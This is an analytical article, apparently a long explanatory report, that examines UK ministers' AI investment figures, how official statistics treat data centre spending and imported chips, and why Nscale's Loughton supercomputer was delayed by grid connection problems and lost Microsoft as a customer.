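Ministers have mostly quoted three sums: more than £100bn for the AI sector as a whole, £68bn for investment since January 2025, and £28bn for the AI Growth Zones. Most of the £28bn should be included in the £68bn, because the zones all date from 2025 or later, and the £68bn should be included in the £100bn. Adding the three together would count the Lanarkshire site three times.

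| Total | Published by DSIT | Period | Coverage | Official wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than £100bn | March 2026 | Since July 2024 | The AI sector | "has attracted"; later "have pledged" |
| £68bn | 29 January 2026 | Since January 2025 | "Investment", with no further description | "pledged" |
| £28.2bn | 29 January 2026 | Since the zones began in 2025 | Five AI Growth Zones | "generating"; also "expected to support" |

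### The £100bn and the £68bn

DSIT told the Guardian that the AI sector "has attracted" the £100bn, while Narayan wrote on 30 March that firms "have pledged" it. The two statements are partly compatible, because a government can attract a pledge, but neither shows how much of the money companies had begun to spend.

Narayan was replying to a question about how the department verified the "value and form" of companies' commitments. He described no verification process and instead mentioned that Britain ranked third in the world for private investment in AI and second for the number of AI start-ups. He gave the same answer, word for word, to a second question about whether the department audited the commitments in its press announcements.

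The £100bn seems to have grown from a running total begun soon after the 2024 election. In January 2025 the UK government counted more than £25bn for new data centres announced since July. It then added £14bn announced in the week of the Action Plan. Nearly all of that came from Nscale's £2bn and Vantage's pledge of over £12bn, according to City AM's *UK set for AI tech boost as millions of pounds injected*. The UK government's *UK AI sector attracts £200 million a day in private investment* described the resulting £39bn as money "funnelled into" the sector day by day since the summer. Companies could not yet have spent the £14bn, because they had announced it only that week.

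By September 2025 the total was £75bn. In late November TBC's *UK announces billions more investment in AI* (2025) reported a government figure of more than £78bn and described the money as already invested. The total had risen by only about £3bn, although a ministerial statement on Parallel Parliament (2025) said that companies had committed £24.25bn "in this last month alone". Either the £78bn left out most of the new money or the government had dropped some older pledges.

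The £68bn first appeared in an infographic, where the UK government gave its source as "DSIT Analysis, 2026" and listed no projects. Even its starting date is uncertain. The infographic counts from January 2025, but Narayan told entrepreneurs in February that "we" had secured the same sum since he took office, which was in September. The government's earlier announcements allow a rough reconstruction:

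| Period | Newly announced | Running total since July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 to mid-January 2025 | £39bn | £39bn |
| Mid-January to mid-September 2025 | £5bn | £44bn |
| President Trump's state visit, September 2025 | £31bn | £75bn |
| Month to 24 November 2025 | £24.25bn | £99.25bn |
| Lanarkshire, 29 January 2026 | £8.2bn | £107.45bn |

The last four rows add up to £68.45bn, and the whole table to "more than £100bn". That is a good match, but it could be a coincidence, because the £14bn from January 2025, the £31bn and the £24.25bn add up to £69.25bn, which is nearly as close.

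If the reconstruction is right, the total counts some money twice. The £8.2bn for Lanarkshire included £1.5bn that CoreWeave had already announced in September. The double count may be larger in South Wales. The November statement credited a new zone there with £10bn of "planned inward investment" from companies including Vantage and Microsoft, but did not separate this from the national pledges that Vantage (£12bn) and Microsoft (£22bn) had already made.

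The problem at Loughton is different, because two companies made pledges that covered the same machines. Nscale was to install the GPUs and Microsoft was to use them. If Nscale's £2bn includes buying the GPUs, and Microsoft's £22bn includes paying Nscale for their use, adding the two pledges counts part of the cost twice, even if each company described its own plans accurately.

The government also defines investment broadly. In June 2026, its *Britain powers ahead on AI with billions of pounds of new investment* listed hiring plans alongside a $300m funding round for PhysicsX, an AI company, partly to pay for "global expansion". A funding round raises real money, but the company can spend it outside Britain. Such rounds are small compared with the pledges. According to the January infographic, British AI firms raised £6bn in 2025.

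### The growth zones

The £28.2bn for the zones comes from the UK government's progress report of 29 January 2026, which said the five zones were "generating £28.2 billion in investment, creating more than 15,000 jobs". On the same day, DSIT told Parliament that the zones were "expected to support up to 15,000 jobs and at least £28 billion" (UK Parliament, *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone Designation and Delivery Update*, 2026). So one department gave 15,000 as both the minimum and the maximum number of jobs, and described the same investment as both happening and expected.

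If the government counted both in full, South Wales and Lanarkshire together account for £18.2bn, nearly two-thirds of the total. A single cancellation could therefore reduce the total substantially.

A day earlier, Kendall (2026) had given a much higher figure in *Liz Kendall's speech at Bloomberg*, saying that four zones would help to "create more than 10,000 jobs, and generate £100 billion of investment". The government's figure therefore fell by more than £70bn overnight, even though the addition of Lanarkshire had increased the number of zones.

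Kendall's £100bn almost certainly came from the November 2025 statement on growth zones, published by UK Parliament, which also mentioned "over ten thousand jobs". That figure was a forecast of what companies might invest in response to a policy, whereas DSIT's £100bn is the total that companies across the whole sector have already pledged. Because the two figures happen to be the same, it is easy to cite one as evidence for the other.

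Kendall's later figure of £40bn did not last either, and Narayan was still using "£28 billion-plus" when he appeared before the Business and Trade Committee in July. By then OpenAI had paused Stargate UK, part of which was planned for the North East. The pause may not have affected the total, since OpenAI never gave a figure for the project, but without a list of the projects it includes, nobody outside government can tell.

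### From a press release to a running building

A data centre has to pass through roughly seven stages, and the size of a total depends on the stage at which someone counts it. Suppose a developer announces a campus of four identical data centres at £2bn each. Two years later it might have got this far:

| Stage | What the developer has | Data centres at this stage or beyond | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
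| Intention | A public plan and an estimated cost | 4 | £8bn |
| Land | A purchase, a lease or an option to buy | 4 | £8bn |
| Planning consent | Permission to build | 3 | £6bn |
| Power | A grid connection of a stated size, with a date | 2 | £4bn |
| Finance | Lenders or shareholders bound to provide the money | 1 | £2bn |
| Construction | Builders on site, and later the computers | 1 | £2bn |
| Operation | Computers running for customers | 0 | £0 |

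A minister could call this an £8bn investment and a bank could call it a £2bn one, but even £2bn is more than the developer has spent. Narayan told the committee that chips make up 70% to 75% of the value of a data centre, and they are installed near the end of construction. If the shell of the first data centre is half built, the developer may have spent only £300m.

The stages do not always come in this order. Some developers apply for power before they own any land, and some lenders want a signed customer before they look at anything else. The early stages are also much cheaper than the later ones. An option on a field might cost a few thousand pounds, and the developer can abandon it. Finance is usually the most informative stage for an outsider, because by then someone other than the developer has studied the project and put money at risk.

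Another weakness of a running total of announcements is that it falls only if somebody removes the failed projects. If the developer in the example abandons its last two data centres, it will probably not issue a press release about it. The £8bn stays in the total, and next year's announcements are added to it.

A table like the one above, filled in with real projects, would have answered most of the Guardian's questions.

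### How official statistics differ

Government statisticians already distinguish between announced and actual investment. The UK government's *Overview of Greenfield foreign direct investment (FDI) 2003 to 2024* warns that the capital spending companies announce in a year differs from the spending "realised" in that year. (Greenfield investment means building something new abroad, as opposed to buying an existing company.)

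Its figures come from fDi Markets, a Financial Times database of individual projects. The UK government explains that when a company does not disclose a project's cost or number of jobs, "a proprietary algorithm estimates" them. A total based on this data may therefore include numbers that did not come from the companies or their accounts.

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) measures foreign direct investment differently, mainly by surveying foreign-owned companies in Britain about money that crossed the border. The ONS generally counts funding from overseas as direct investment if the investor holds at least 10% of the voting power. If an American company builds a data centre in Kent with a loan from a London bank, the loan adds nothing to foreign direct investment. If the same company buys an existing British data centre business, the purchase counts even though it involves no construction.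 The flows are also net, so money that foreign owners withdraw reduces them.

Announced totals and recorded investment can therefore differ widely. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* (2025) counted 51 AI-related inward investment projects in 2024, worth more than £15bn. The ONS put inward direct investment in the whole economy that year at £13.4bn, down £27.9bn from 2023. This means that ministers cannot treat an announced sum as money that has entered the country, though it doesn't prove that the AI projects were phantom.

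Business investment is a better test because it covers spending on lasting assets, whoever finances it. It is part of capital formation, the national-accounts measure of spending on assets such as buildings and equipment, including imported equipment. It excludes wages and electricity, so most of the half of Microsoft's £22bn that was for running costs would not count. The ONS also assigns each asset to one "economic owner", the business that takes on the risks and rewards of using it. If Nscale owns a GPU and Microsoft rents it briefly, the GPU is counted once, as Nscale's investment.

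The ONS cannot, however, separate data centres from other business investment. Its surveys classify a company by its main activity, so a data centre that belongs to a property company appears under real estate. The ONS expects to start using a new industrial classification in 2031 at the earliest, but says the change will not make data centres more visible. It also has no source for companies' expected spending, and cautions that a proposal to build a data centre "does not automatically translate into completion".

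The ONS's nearest figure is £11.2bn for digital infrastructure in 2025. The ONS describes this as research that "should not be used for policy- or decision-making", and it covers much more than data centres. Half of it, £5.6bn, went on buildings and structures, including fibre-optic cables, and £3.8bn went on software and databases. Computer hardware came to only £0.7bn, but that was 54.6% more than in 2024 and the highest since 2006.

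The rise in hardware supports the government's claim that something is happening, but the amount is small. At Nvidia's figure of about £92,000 per GPU, £0.7bn would buy about 7,600 GPUs, a third of the number planned for Loughton alone. The actual national figure is probably higher, because the ONS measure covers only telecommunications and data-hosting companies and would miss computers bought by property or software companies.

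The ONS's *Infrastructure in the UK, investment and net stocks* (2026) puts all private-sector infrastructure investment in 2025 at £31.3bn in 2023 prices. Companies pledged about as much for AI and technology during President Trump's visit, though those pledges cover several years.

Private data give a more direct estimate. According to Reuters' *UK data centre spend to soar to £10 billion a year* (2025), the construction data firm Barbour ABI put spending on new data centres at £1.75bn in 2024 and forecast £2.38bn for 2025 and £10bn a year by 2029. Because these figures track construction, they probably leave out most of the computers. If they do, and if Narayan is right about the share of spending that goes on chips, total spending in 2025 would have been roughly £8bn to £9.5bn.

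The same adjustment makes the pledges look less extravagant as a forecast. The ONS cites another Barbour ABI estimate of over £25bn for the five years to 2029, which would become £83bn to £100bn with chips included. This is generous, because many of those data centres will hold ordinary computers that cost much less than GPUs. Still, £100bn is not an absurd guess at what companies might spend on British data centres by the end of the decade, though it is far more than they had spent by March 2026.

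Electricity use provides a check that does not depend on how investment is defined. The energy department found that data centres serving outside customers used 4.5 terawatt-hours in 2024, 41% more than in 2020, while their number rose from 221 to 239. A single 500MW site, the size proposed for Lanarkshire, would use about 4.4 terawatt-hours a year at full power, so electricity use will clearly rise if the large pledges become working data centres.

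### "23 times faster"

Kendall also said in her January speech, without giving a source, that the UK AI sector "grew 23 times faster than the economy as a whole" last year. Ministers could use this claim to defend the pledges.

The likeliest source is the government's AI sector study, which the consultancy Perspective Economics led and DSIT published in September 2025. It estimates that the sector's gross value added rose 103%, from £5.8bn in 2023 to £11.8bn in 2024. Gross value added is the value of what firms produce minus the cost of the goods and services they buy to produce it. Dividing 103% by 23 gives 4.5%, a plausible growth rate for the whole economy in 2024 before adjusting for inflation. If the number came from this study, it applies to 2024, whereas Kendall said it applied to the year just ended.

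An earlier version of the claim was much stronger. Computer Weekly's *UK AI sector balloons by 85% to 5,800 companies* reported that Feryal Clark, then AI minister, wrote in the study's foreword that the sector had grown 150 times faster than the economy since 2022. Ulster University's copy of the abstract, *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024*, still includes that sentence, but the foreword on the government's website no longer does.

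Clark's figure of 150 probably came from comparing growth that included inflation with growth that excluded it. The sector's value added grew by 219% between 2022 and 2024, before adjusting for inflation. A 150th of that is about 1.5%, which is close to the economy's growth over those two years after inflation.

Even the lower multiple partly reflects a change in which companies the researchers counted. The number of firms in the study rose by 58% in a year. Among them were 165 large companies that had started to sell AI services or describe their existing products as AI. For "diversified" companies, which also do other things, the researchers used web data to estimate how many employees work on AI, then counted a share of the company's revenue based on that estimate. These companies produced 96% of the sector's extra revenue. Revenue at companies that mainly sell AI grew by 9%.

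None of this has much bearing on the disputed projects. The study measures what AI companies produced in 2024, and most of the pledges came later. An unbuilt data centre adds nothing to value added, so the sector could have grown just as fast if all the pledges had been phantom. Fast growth does make new data centres more likely to find customers, because the sector will need more computing power.

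## Whether imported chips count as investment in Britain

CoreWeave promised in May 2024 to open two British data centres that year, and both were running by December. Nobody disputes that the computers exist, so the dispute over CoreWeave's £1bn is about whether buying them was an investment in Britain.

### CoreWeave's £1bn

CoreWeave said only that it planned to "open" the data centres, which need not mean building them, but SiliconANGLE reported the same day that the facilities "will be built". Donelan's promise of new data centres also gave the impression that they would be built.

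In the UK government's *Leading tech firms invest over £2 billion in the UK in one week*, ministers added CoreWeave's £1bn to £250m that Siemens Healthineers was putting into a factory for MRI magnets and more than $1.05bn that the self-driving company Wayve had raised. Donelan said the technology sector "has received £2billion of private investment in a single week", although about half of that was money CoreWeave had only just said it would spend.

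In January 2025 CoreWeave (2025) announced that its Crawley site had gone live in October and its London Docklands site in December, both with Nvidia's H200 chips. It named its partners as Digital Realty in Crawley and Global Switch in Docklands, which both let out data centre space, so its use of their data centres was public more than a year before the Guardian wrote about it. Rachel Reeves, then Labour's chancellor, called the investment "exactly the kind we want to see", which meant that ministers from both parties had welcomed the same £1bn.

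The Guardian also reported that the buildings dated from 2002 and 2015. CoreWeave replied that installing chips in existing sites was "industry-standard", and that the chips, leases, power, an office and staff made up the whole £1bn.

CoreWeave is right about the industry. The ONS lists "co-location" as one of the ordinary types of data centre. In this arrangement, a specialist company runs the building and supplies power, cooling and security, while several tenants install their own servers. The industry also uses the term "data centre" loosely. Global Switch's chief executive called the Docklands installation CoreWeave's "first data centre in London", although it was on Global Switch's own campus. But most people would have understood Donelan to mean buildings, and CoreWeave did not add any buildings.

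Renting had a large advantage in speed, because the buildings already had power and cooling. In a later statement about its Scottish plans, published by DC Post MEA, CoreWeave said its first pledge had brought "two new AI data centres online in just six months", though the second took about seven. Nscale chose to build from scratch at Loughton, and thirteen months after its announcement the site was still a scaffolding yard. For anyone who simply wanted more GPUs in Britain in 2024, CoreWeave's method was better. The overall gain is less certain, because another tenant might have rented the same space.

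### How the national accounts treat the money

Gross domestic product (GDP) measures what an economy produces within its borders. One way to calculate it is to add up spending on finished goods and services:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Investment here is mainly capital formation. Statisticians subtract imports at the end because the other items include spending on things that other countries made.

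If a company buys £700m of servers from abroad and installs them in Crawley, the purchase adds £700m to capital formation, because the company will use the servers for more than a year. It also adds £700m to imports, which are subtracted in calculating GDP, so GDP stays the same. The subtraction only removes spending already counted as investment, and does not mean that imports shrink the economy.

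A minister who calls imported GPUs an investment in Britain is therefore correct in the statistical sense. The ONS points out that they add to the country's stock of equipment and so to what the economy can produce later. The purchase itself does not directly add to British output, although most people would expect a £1bn investment to do so.

Whether the chips count also depends on who owns them. The ONS credits equipment to its economic owner, so chips in Crawley on an ordinary rental from a New York leasing company might not appear in British capital formation.

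Much of CoreWeave's list consists of leases, power and wages. These are running costs and, like the running costs in Microsoft's £22bn, do not count as capital formation. A company that includes them in an investment total can also increase the total by counting more years of them. Counting five years' rent on a hall instead of two, for example, raises the total without changing the hall or the chips in it.

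These running costs are the part of CoreWeave's £1bn that least deserves to be called investment, but they probably add more to British incomes, pound for pound, than the chips do. The staff live in Britain, and the landlord and the electricity supplier employ people there, so this may be the part of the money that stayed in the country.

### After the computers are switched on

The larger contribution to GDP comes later, when the company rents out its computing power. The ONS counts these services as British output whoever owns the machines. If a British business used to rent computing power from a data centre in Norway, Britain now produces a service it used to import. If the customer is in Germany, the service is an export.

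In an invented example, a data centre with £725m of chips sells £350m of computing a year and spends £70m on electricity, maintenance and other supplies. The remaining £280m is its value added, which counts towards GDP. Of that, £5m might go on wages. Most of the rest covers the chips' fall in value as they wear out or become obsolete. GDP includes this money because it is a "gross" measure, calculated before subtracting the fall in value of equipment.

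The chips lose value quickly. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* gives figures from Foxconn, a Taiwanese manufacturer of AI servers, for a data centre with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. The electricity would cost $1.3bn a year, and the hardware would lose about six times as much in value. At that rate, the computers would be worth nothing after roughly four years. In the example, the chips would lose about £180m in value a year, leaving about £95m for taxes, lenders and shareholders.

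If the owner is American, much of that £95m leaves the country. GDP still includes it, because the data centre produced it in Britain. Statisticians subtract income that goes to foreign owners only when they calculate gross national income, which measures what a country's residents earn. Politicians quote that figure much less often than GDP.

Burnham's government has said it wants more British ownership of technology, according to The Star's *AI boom is starting to show in UK economy's performance* (2026). That would keep more of the profit in Britain but would not change the import bill, because a British-owned neocloud in London buys the same chips from the same American company as a foreign-owned one.

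The national figures so far largely fit this accounting. The Star reported that spending on plant and machinery reached £22.1bn in the second quarter of 2026, close to a record set in early 2022, when the timing of tax breaks had raised spending. An ONS spokesperson attributed the recent high spending to computer hardware and government purchases of weapons systems. The ONS also found that imports of computers and communications equipment rose by £4.7bn between 2024 and 2025. These figures cover every industry, so they include office laptops and network equipment as well as GPUs. They make it likely that companies are buying more computers, but a rise in investment accompanied by a similar rise in imports is weak evidence of growth.

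### How much of the cost is chips

Narayan gave his figure of 70% to 75% at a hearing recorded in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). He added that most of this value went to the United States and "ultimately in large part to Taiwan and Korea". He had no obvious reason to exaggerate, since he was defending the growth zones and a lower figure would have suited him better.

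Foxconn's figures roughly support him. The company put the full cost of a 1GW data centre at up to $47bn, including up to 3,557 server racks at about $9.1m each. The racks would therefore cost $32.4bn, or 69% of the total.

The share is much lower if "chips" means only GPUs. Bernstein, an investment research firm, estimated a total cost of about $35bn per gigawatt, roughly 39% of it for GPUs, according to Business Insider. Racks also contain ordinary processors, memory and networking equipment. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, which also draws on Bernstein's research, puts mechanical and electrical systems at close to a third of spending, so all the computing equipment could not be much more than two-thirds. Narayan's estimate is reasonable, if a little high, for everything inside the racks, but far too high for GPUs alone. The wider definition is better for measuring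 imports, because Britain also buys most of the other equipment from abroad.

Ofgem, the energy regulator, provides a separate check. To set a proposed fee for data centres that want a grid connection, it asked developers what their projects would cost. The average in Ofgem's *Curate* (2026) was £9.5m per megawatt, a little over a quarter of Foxconn's figure, which comes to about £35m at the exchange rate of summer 2026. Ofgem does not say whether its average includes chips, but three pieces of evidence suggest that it mostly leaves them out:

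- **Construction costs are similar.** The consultancy KPMG put British construction costs at $8.5m per megawatt (about £6.3m), excluding the equipment that tenants install. Turner & Townsend's *Data centre construction cost index 2025-2026* also covers construction only, and its figure for London was $12m per megawatt (about £8.9m), according to Nasni Consultants' *Rush to Build AI Data Centers Pushes Global Infrastructure to Limits*.
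- **Ofgem's model earns a landlord's rent.** It tested its fee on an imaginary 100MW data centre that charges £125 a month for each kilowatt, or £150m a year. At Foxconn's prices the racks for such a site would cost about £2.4bn. The rent would take 16 years to cover them, and they would be obsolete after about four.
- **The rest of Foxconn's estimate is close.** Without the racks, its data centre would cost about £11m per megawatt.

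Some developers may still have included computers. The seven smallest projects in the returns from local electricity networks averaged £27m per megawatt, but the median was about £9.5m, so a few expensive ones must have pulled the average up. Ofgem removed outliers before it calculated its overall figure.

If an AI data centre costs £9.5m per megawatt without chips, and chips make up 70% to 75% of the total, the complete data centre should cost between £31.7m and £38m per megawatt. This range combines two separate estimates, and nobody has published it as a finding. Foxconn's £35m falls inside the range. Nscale's plan for Loughton, £2bn for 50MW, comes to £40m, just above it, while Bernstein's estimate of about £26m is well below. The figures agree reasonably well given that costs vary with servers, design, location and financing, as Epoch AI, a research group, notes of its own cost model.

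### A £1bn pledge, worked through

The table applies the middle of Narayan's range to a company that spends £1bn on a new data centre. It assumes that all the chips are imported. It also assumes £75m of other imported equipment, such as generators and transformers, but that figure is a guess.

| Spending | Amount | Added to capital formation | Added to imports | Added directly to GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
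| Chips | £725m | £725m | £725m | £0 |
| Imported power and cooling equipment | £75m | £75m | £75m | £0 |
| British construction and equipment | £200m | £200m | £0 | £200m |
| Total | £1,000m | £1,000m | £800m | £200m |

All £1bn counts as capital formation, but only a fifth of it pays for work done in Britain. The £275m not spent on chips would pay for a data centre of about 29MW at Ofgem's cost per megawatt. That data centre would hold about 13,000 GPUs at the density Nscale planned for Loughton.

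CoreWeave's £1bn would break down differently, because it did not pay for a building. If it also spent £725m on chips, the other £275m would have gone on leases, power, staff and the office. Capital formation would be little more than the cost of the chips, and the direct addition to GDP would be close to zero until CoreWeave started selling computing power. Its actual split could be quite different, since a tenant that counts only a year or two of running costs could easily spend 90% of its total on chips.

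The critics are therefore right that most of a sum like this is not spent in the British economy. But Britain still benefits, because a university or start-up can rent a GPU in Crawley whether or not the building is new, and it makes no difference to the user that the chip came from Taiwan. Airlines based in Britain likewise fly imported aircraft, which are not dismissed as phantom investment.

The comparison with aircraft also shows the limits of the defence. CoreWeave chooses its customers, and it said only that the two sites would serve "the region", so British users may get a small part of the capacity. A tenant can also remove its servers when the lease ends and install them in another country, while a data centre built in Crawley has to stay there. If demand is weak, an imported chip earns nothing but loses value just as quickly.

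To address the import problem, Narayan suggested making some of the chips in south Wales, Scotland and the north of England. Chips made in British factories would add to GDP as soon as a company bought them. If British companies only designed the chips and factories in Taiwan made them, Britain would earn the design income but still import the hardware.

### Permanent jobs

GPUs need very little attention once they are running, so a pledge that consists mostly of chips creates few permanent jobs. CoreWeave planned to employ roughly 30 people in London, working in software and support engineering, business operations, finance and sales. The landlords were responsible for looking after the buildings in Crawley and Docklands, both of which existed before CoreWeave arrived.

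Loughton has the clearest jobs figure for a single purpose-built site. *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* (Ingham, 2026) reported that Nscale's project was still expected to create 250 permanent jobs when it opened. That is five per megawatt, or one for every £8m. In Lanarkshire, the developer gives a figure of about 800 jobs in AI work or running the data centres, which is fewer than two per megawatt, or one for every £10m.

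On these ratios, the 29MW data centre in the table would employ between 45 and 145 people. But all the figures are forecasts from companies that wanted public support. They may also count different kinds of jobs, since the Lanarkshire figure includes AI jobs that might be in nearby offices.

Under the plans announced in May 2024, Siemens Healthineers was to spend £250m on a factory "supporting more than 1,300 skilled jobs", or about £190,000 per job. CoreWeave was to spend four times as much and employ about 30 people at its headquarters, or about £33m per job. The comparison is not quite fair, because "supporting" probably includes people who already worked for Siemens, and the government hoped that the businesses renting CoreWeave's chips would also create jobs. Those jobs would depend on what the businesses do with the chips.

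## Whether the Loughton supercomputer was ever on course

Nscale's data centre at Loughton, which the government announced on 13 January 2025, still had no computers in early December 2026, weeks before the end of the quarter in which Nscale had said it would open. CoreWeave, by contrast, had both its British sites running about seven months after it promised them. Nscale blames the electricity grid for the delay. Its critics say that the company and the government announced an opening date before anyone had the permission, power or customers to meet it. Both explanations could be partly right.

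### The contract and the land

In January 2025 the UK government announced a signed contract for Loughton, while Nscale referred to the purchase of a site. When the Guardian asked about the $2.5bn investment a year later, DSIT replied that it was "not a formal contract, rather an intention to commit capital".

That reply does not quite settle the matter. The $2.5bn was Nscale's plan for the whole country up to 2028 and, according to Computer Weekly, also covered factory-built modular data centres. The contract in the government's press release was for Loughton alone. Both statements could be true if Nscale had signed something for Loughton but nothing for the total. But a developer signs contracts with a landowner, a network operator, a builder and eventually its customers, and a contract to buy land does not oblige anyone to build on it. An official may have confused a land contract with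 a contract to build, though DSIT has not said so.

A company usually owes money if it breaks a building contract, but not if it only changes its plans. Loughton also had no publicly announced customer until September 2025, so for the first eight months nobody outside Nscale is known to have had the right to insist that it build anything.

Nscale's company filings do not show whether it bought the site. Companies House keeps records of directors, shares and loans secured on a company's assets, but HM Land Registry records who owns land, and developers often hold a site through a subsidiary. In October 2025 Nscale's holding company registered the full repayment of three secured loans, but the list of filings does not show whether land in Essex was part of the security. Nscale could have bought the site even though the scaffolding firm was still there in 2026, because a buyer with no immediate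 use for a yard may well let the occupant stay and pay rent.

The Guardian also noted that Nscale's accounts were overdue. The company filed them nearly ten weeks late, on 9 March 2026, the day the article appeared. Late accounts are a bad sign in a company that ministers had praised as a national leader, but many young companies file late and still complete their building projects.

### Microsoft's 23,000 GPUs

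Microsoft was the project's first known customer. In September 2025 it agreed to lease computing capacity at Loughton, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft pulled out of AI data centre deal with a U.K. startup* (2026). The agreement was worth more to Nscale than the rent, because neoclouds borrow against such contracts.

The plan was for 23,040 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs. Nvidia usually sells these in racks of 72, and 23,040 is exactly 320 racks, so the number looks like it came from an equipment plan rather than being a round figure for a press release. This one site would need almost as many chips as Nscale was running worldwide in the summer of 2026. The Next Web's *Nscale wants a $51bn US IPO* reported that August that the company had about 25,000 running in all its locations. In January 2025, Nscale had promised to open the site within two years.

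Nscale said that its leadership team had built more than 50 data centres. Because the company was so new, they had done most of that work for other employers. Their experience would help them build another data centre, but it could not make a council or a network operator act faster.

Loughton soon became a small part of a much bigger arrangement. On 15 October 2025 Nscale announced an expanded deal to supply Microsoft with 200,000 GPUs in Europe and the United States, which Computer Weekly described as additional to the Loughton agreement. *Nscale inks massive AI infrastructure deal with Microsoft* gives a breakdown that includes Loughton:

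- 104,000 GPUs for a leased data centre in Texas, over 12 to 18 months
- 52,000 for Narvik in Norway
- 23,000 for Loughton, starting in 2027
- 12,600 for Sines in Portugal, starting in the first quarter of 2026

Loughton's share comes to 12%, and of the sites with a stated starting date it had the latest.

Microsoft's arrival also made it harder to defend calling Loughton "sovereign". Nscale has called itself the UK's "only full stack sovereign AI infrastructure provider", as Computer Weekly noted, and Keir Starmer had promoted Loughton as a sovereign data centre. Under the September plan, an American company would rent all or nearly all of the first GPUs. The GPUs would still have been in Essex and subject to British law, so they would have been sovereign in the government's sense, but a British hospital or start-up would probably have had to go through Microsoft to use them.

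### The scaffolding yard

Guardian reporters who visited the Loughton site in February 2026 found scaffolding poles there. Nscale then had between eight and eleven months left to keep its promise. It filed a planning application for the data centre only after the newspaper had sent its questions, and told the Guardian that the project was progressing as envisaged.

It is hard to see how the Loughton supercomputer could have opened in 2026. Councils in England normally have 13 weeks to decide on a large development. Even if Nscale applied in February and the council met that deadline, the company would not have received permission until May. It would then have had about seven months to clear the yard, put up a building, install electrical and cooling plant for 50MW, and fit and test 320 racks of computers. CoreWeave took five to seven months just to get its computers running in buildings that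 already had power and cooling.

Modular construction might have helped, because a factory can assemble the units while builders prepare the ground. Nscale may also have meant that it was on course for early 2027, the date it had given for the GPUs the previous September. A developer with planning permission in May, finished modules and a working grid connection might just have met that date. But in March Computer Weekly was still reporting that Loughton would go live in the last quarter of 2026, which was close to impossible.

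The application counts in Nscale's favour, because one for a data centre of this size requires drawings, surveys and consultants' reports, and a company with no interest in building would be unlikely to go to the trouble. By July Nscale had planning permission, according to The Energy Mag's *Nscale’s £2 Billion UK AI Data Center Reportedly Faces Grid Delay*, which cites the Telegraph. But when it applied, Nscale had already been publicly committed to the site for thirteen months and had had a major customer for five. If it was serious about 2026, it should have applied in the spring of 2025.

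### The missing 90 megawatts

The grid problem became public on 13 July 2026. *Nscale’s £2bn UK data centre hit by grid delays* (Pratty, 2026) reported that the site's 90MW connection would not be ready for an opening in 2027. Until then, the data centre had been due to receive electricity by the end of 2026, according to a BBC report cited by Ingham. The original timetable left no slack, because power was due in the same quarter as the opening and engineers need electricity to test the equipment before customers can use it.

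The July reports did not say how long the delay would be. Nscale was talking to Bloom Energy, a Californian maker of solid oxide fuel cells, about generating power on site. These cells make electricity from natural gas through a chemical reaction at high temperature, without burning it. They still emit carbon dioxide and need a large gas supply, but a company can install them much faster than a network operator can build a substation. About 100 data centres in Britain were planning their own gas-fired power stations, according to InternetUA's *Запуск найбільшого ШІ-центру Британії відклали щонайменше до 2030 року* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on one by TechRadar.

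By August Nscale was looking at other sources of power to keep the project on track for 2027, according to Data Centre Review's *Nscale reportedly targeting $3bn US IPO*. But at the end of September, Euronews' *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* (2026) reported that it might not be ready until the 2030s. The article also said that the 90MW involved, used continuously for a year, is as much electricity as about 315,000 typical British homes consume.

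Accounts differ on who told Nscale. InternetUA names UK Power Networks, which runs the local network in London and the east of England, while The Express Tribune's *Microsoft pulls out of UK data center deal with Nscale, Telegraph reports* (2026) refers to national grid officials. Both may be right, because a local network can deliver only as much power as the high-voltage lines feeding it can carry. National Grid, which owns those lines, told the Guardian it was working with local operators to bring connections forward where possible.

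It is also unclear whether Loughton could have had a smaller supply sooner. The first phase needed 50MW, just over half the connection, and the only detail in the reports is that the network could not provide enough. Perhaps UK Power Networks could have offered 10MW or 20MW in 2027, enough for a modest data centre but not for the country's largest supercomputer. Nobody has published the terms of the offer.

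| Date of statement | Who gave the date | Timetable for Loughton |
|---|---|---|
| 13 January 2025 | UK government | Built by 2026 |
| 13 January 2025 | Nscale | Live in the last quarter of 2026 |
| 16 September 2025 | Nvidia | Built and operating by the end of 2026 |
| 16 September 2025 | Nscale | GPUs in the first quarter of 2027 |
| March 2026 | Computer Weekly | Live in the last quarter of 2026 |
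| July 2026 | Press reports | Grid power too late for an opening in 2027 |
| September 2026 | Press reports | Enough grid power only in the 2030s |

The table shows two delays. In September 2025, the target date slipped from late 2026 to early 2027. At that point nobody had mentioned the grid, and the site had just gained its main customer. Over about ten weeks in the summer of 2026, the date slipped by at least three more years, and that delay was entirely about power.

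### Microsoft leaves

On 18 October 2026 the Telegraph reported that Microsoft had recently ended its agreement for Loughton. Microsoft confirmed this the next day, saying that "this decision relates to a single site" and that it remained committed to working with Nscale, as BNN Bloomberg reported.

Slashdot's *Microsoft Abandons UK AI Supercomputer As Grid Struggles to Keep Up* (2026), which summarises an article in The Register, says that Microsoft left the project after learning that power might not arrive until the early to mid-2030s. Microsoft did not publicly give the grid as its reason, but the order of events suggests that it probably was. Nscale made the same connection, referring to "this unfortunate London-wide grid issue". A customer that had expected GB300 chips in early 2027 would have little use for them in 2032, when they would be several generations old.

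Microsoft may also have had other motives. It was building or renting capacity in many countries, and a delay can give a customer a way out of a deal it no longer wants. But Microsoft kept its other agreements with Nscale, which makes a general loss of interest less likely. Pratty notes that a data centre company sometimes has to compensate its customer if it misses an agreed date, but it is not known whether Nscale had to pay anything.

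According to Ingham, Microsoft had earmarked part of its $30bn British pledge for the Loughton supercomputer. After the exit, it could still meet the pledge by spending that money on other British sites, but Microsoft did not say whether it would in the statements that reporters quoted.

Nscale now has to replace both the power and the customer. Few tenants will sign for a building with no electricity, but a fuel-cell plant is a large expense to take on without a tenant. Nscale said it was still committed to Loughton and was exploring other sources of power, as well as "other expansion sites in the UK". Three months after the reports of talks with Bloom Energy, it had announced no deal.

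### What Nscale told investors

Nscale (2026) announced on 18 September that it had filed a Form S-1, the prospectus a company must give the US regulator before selling shares to the public there. Companies can face lawsuits over false statements in a prospectus, so they usually word it more cautiously than a press release.

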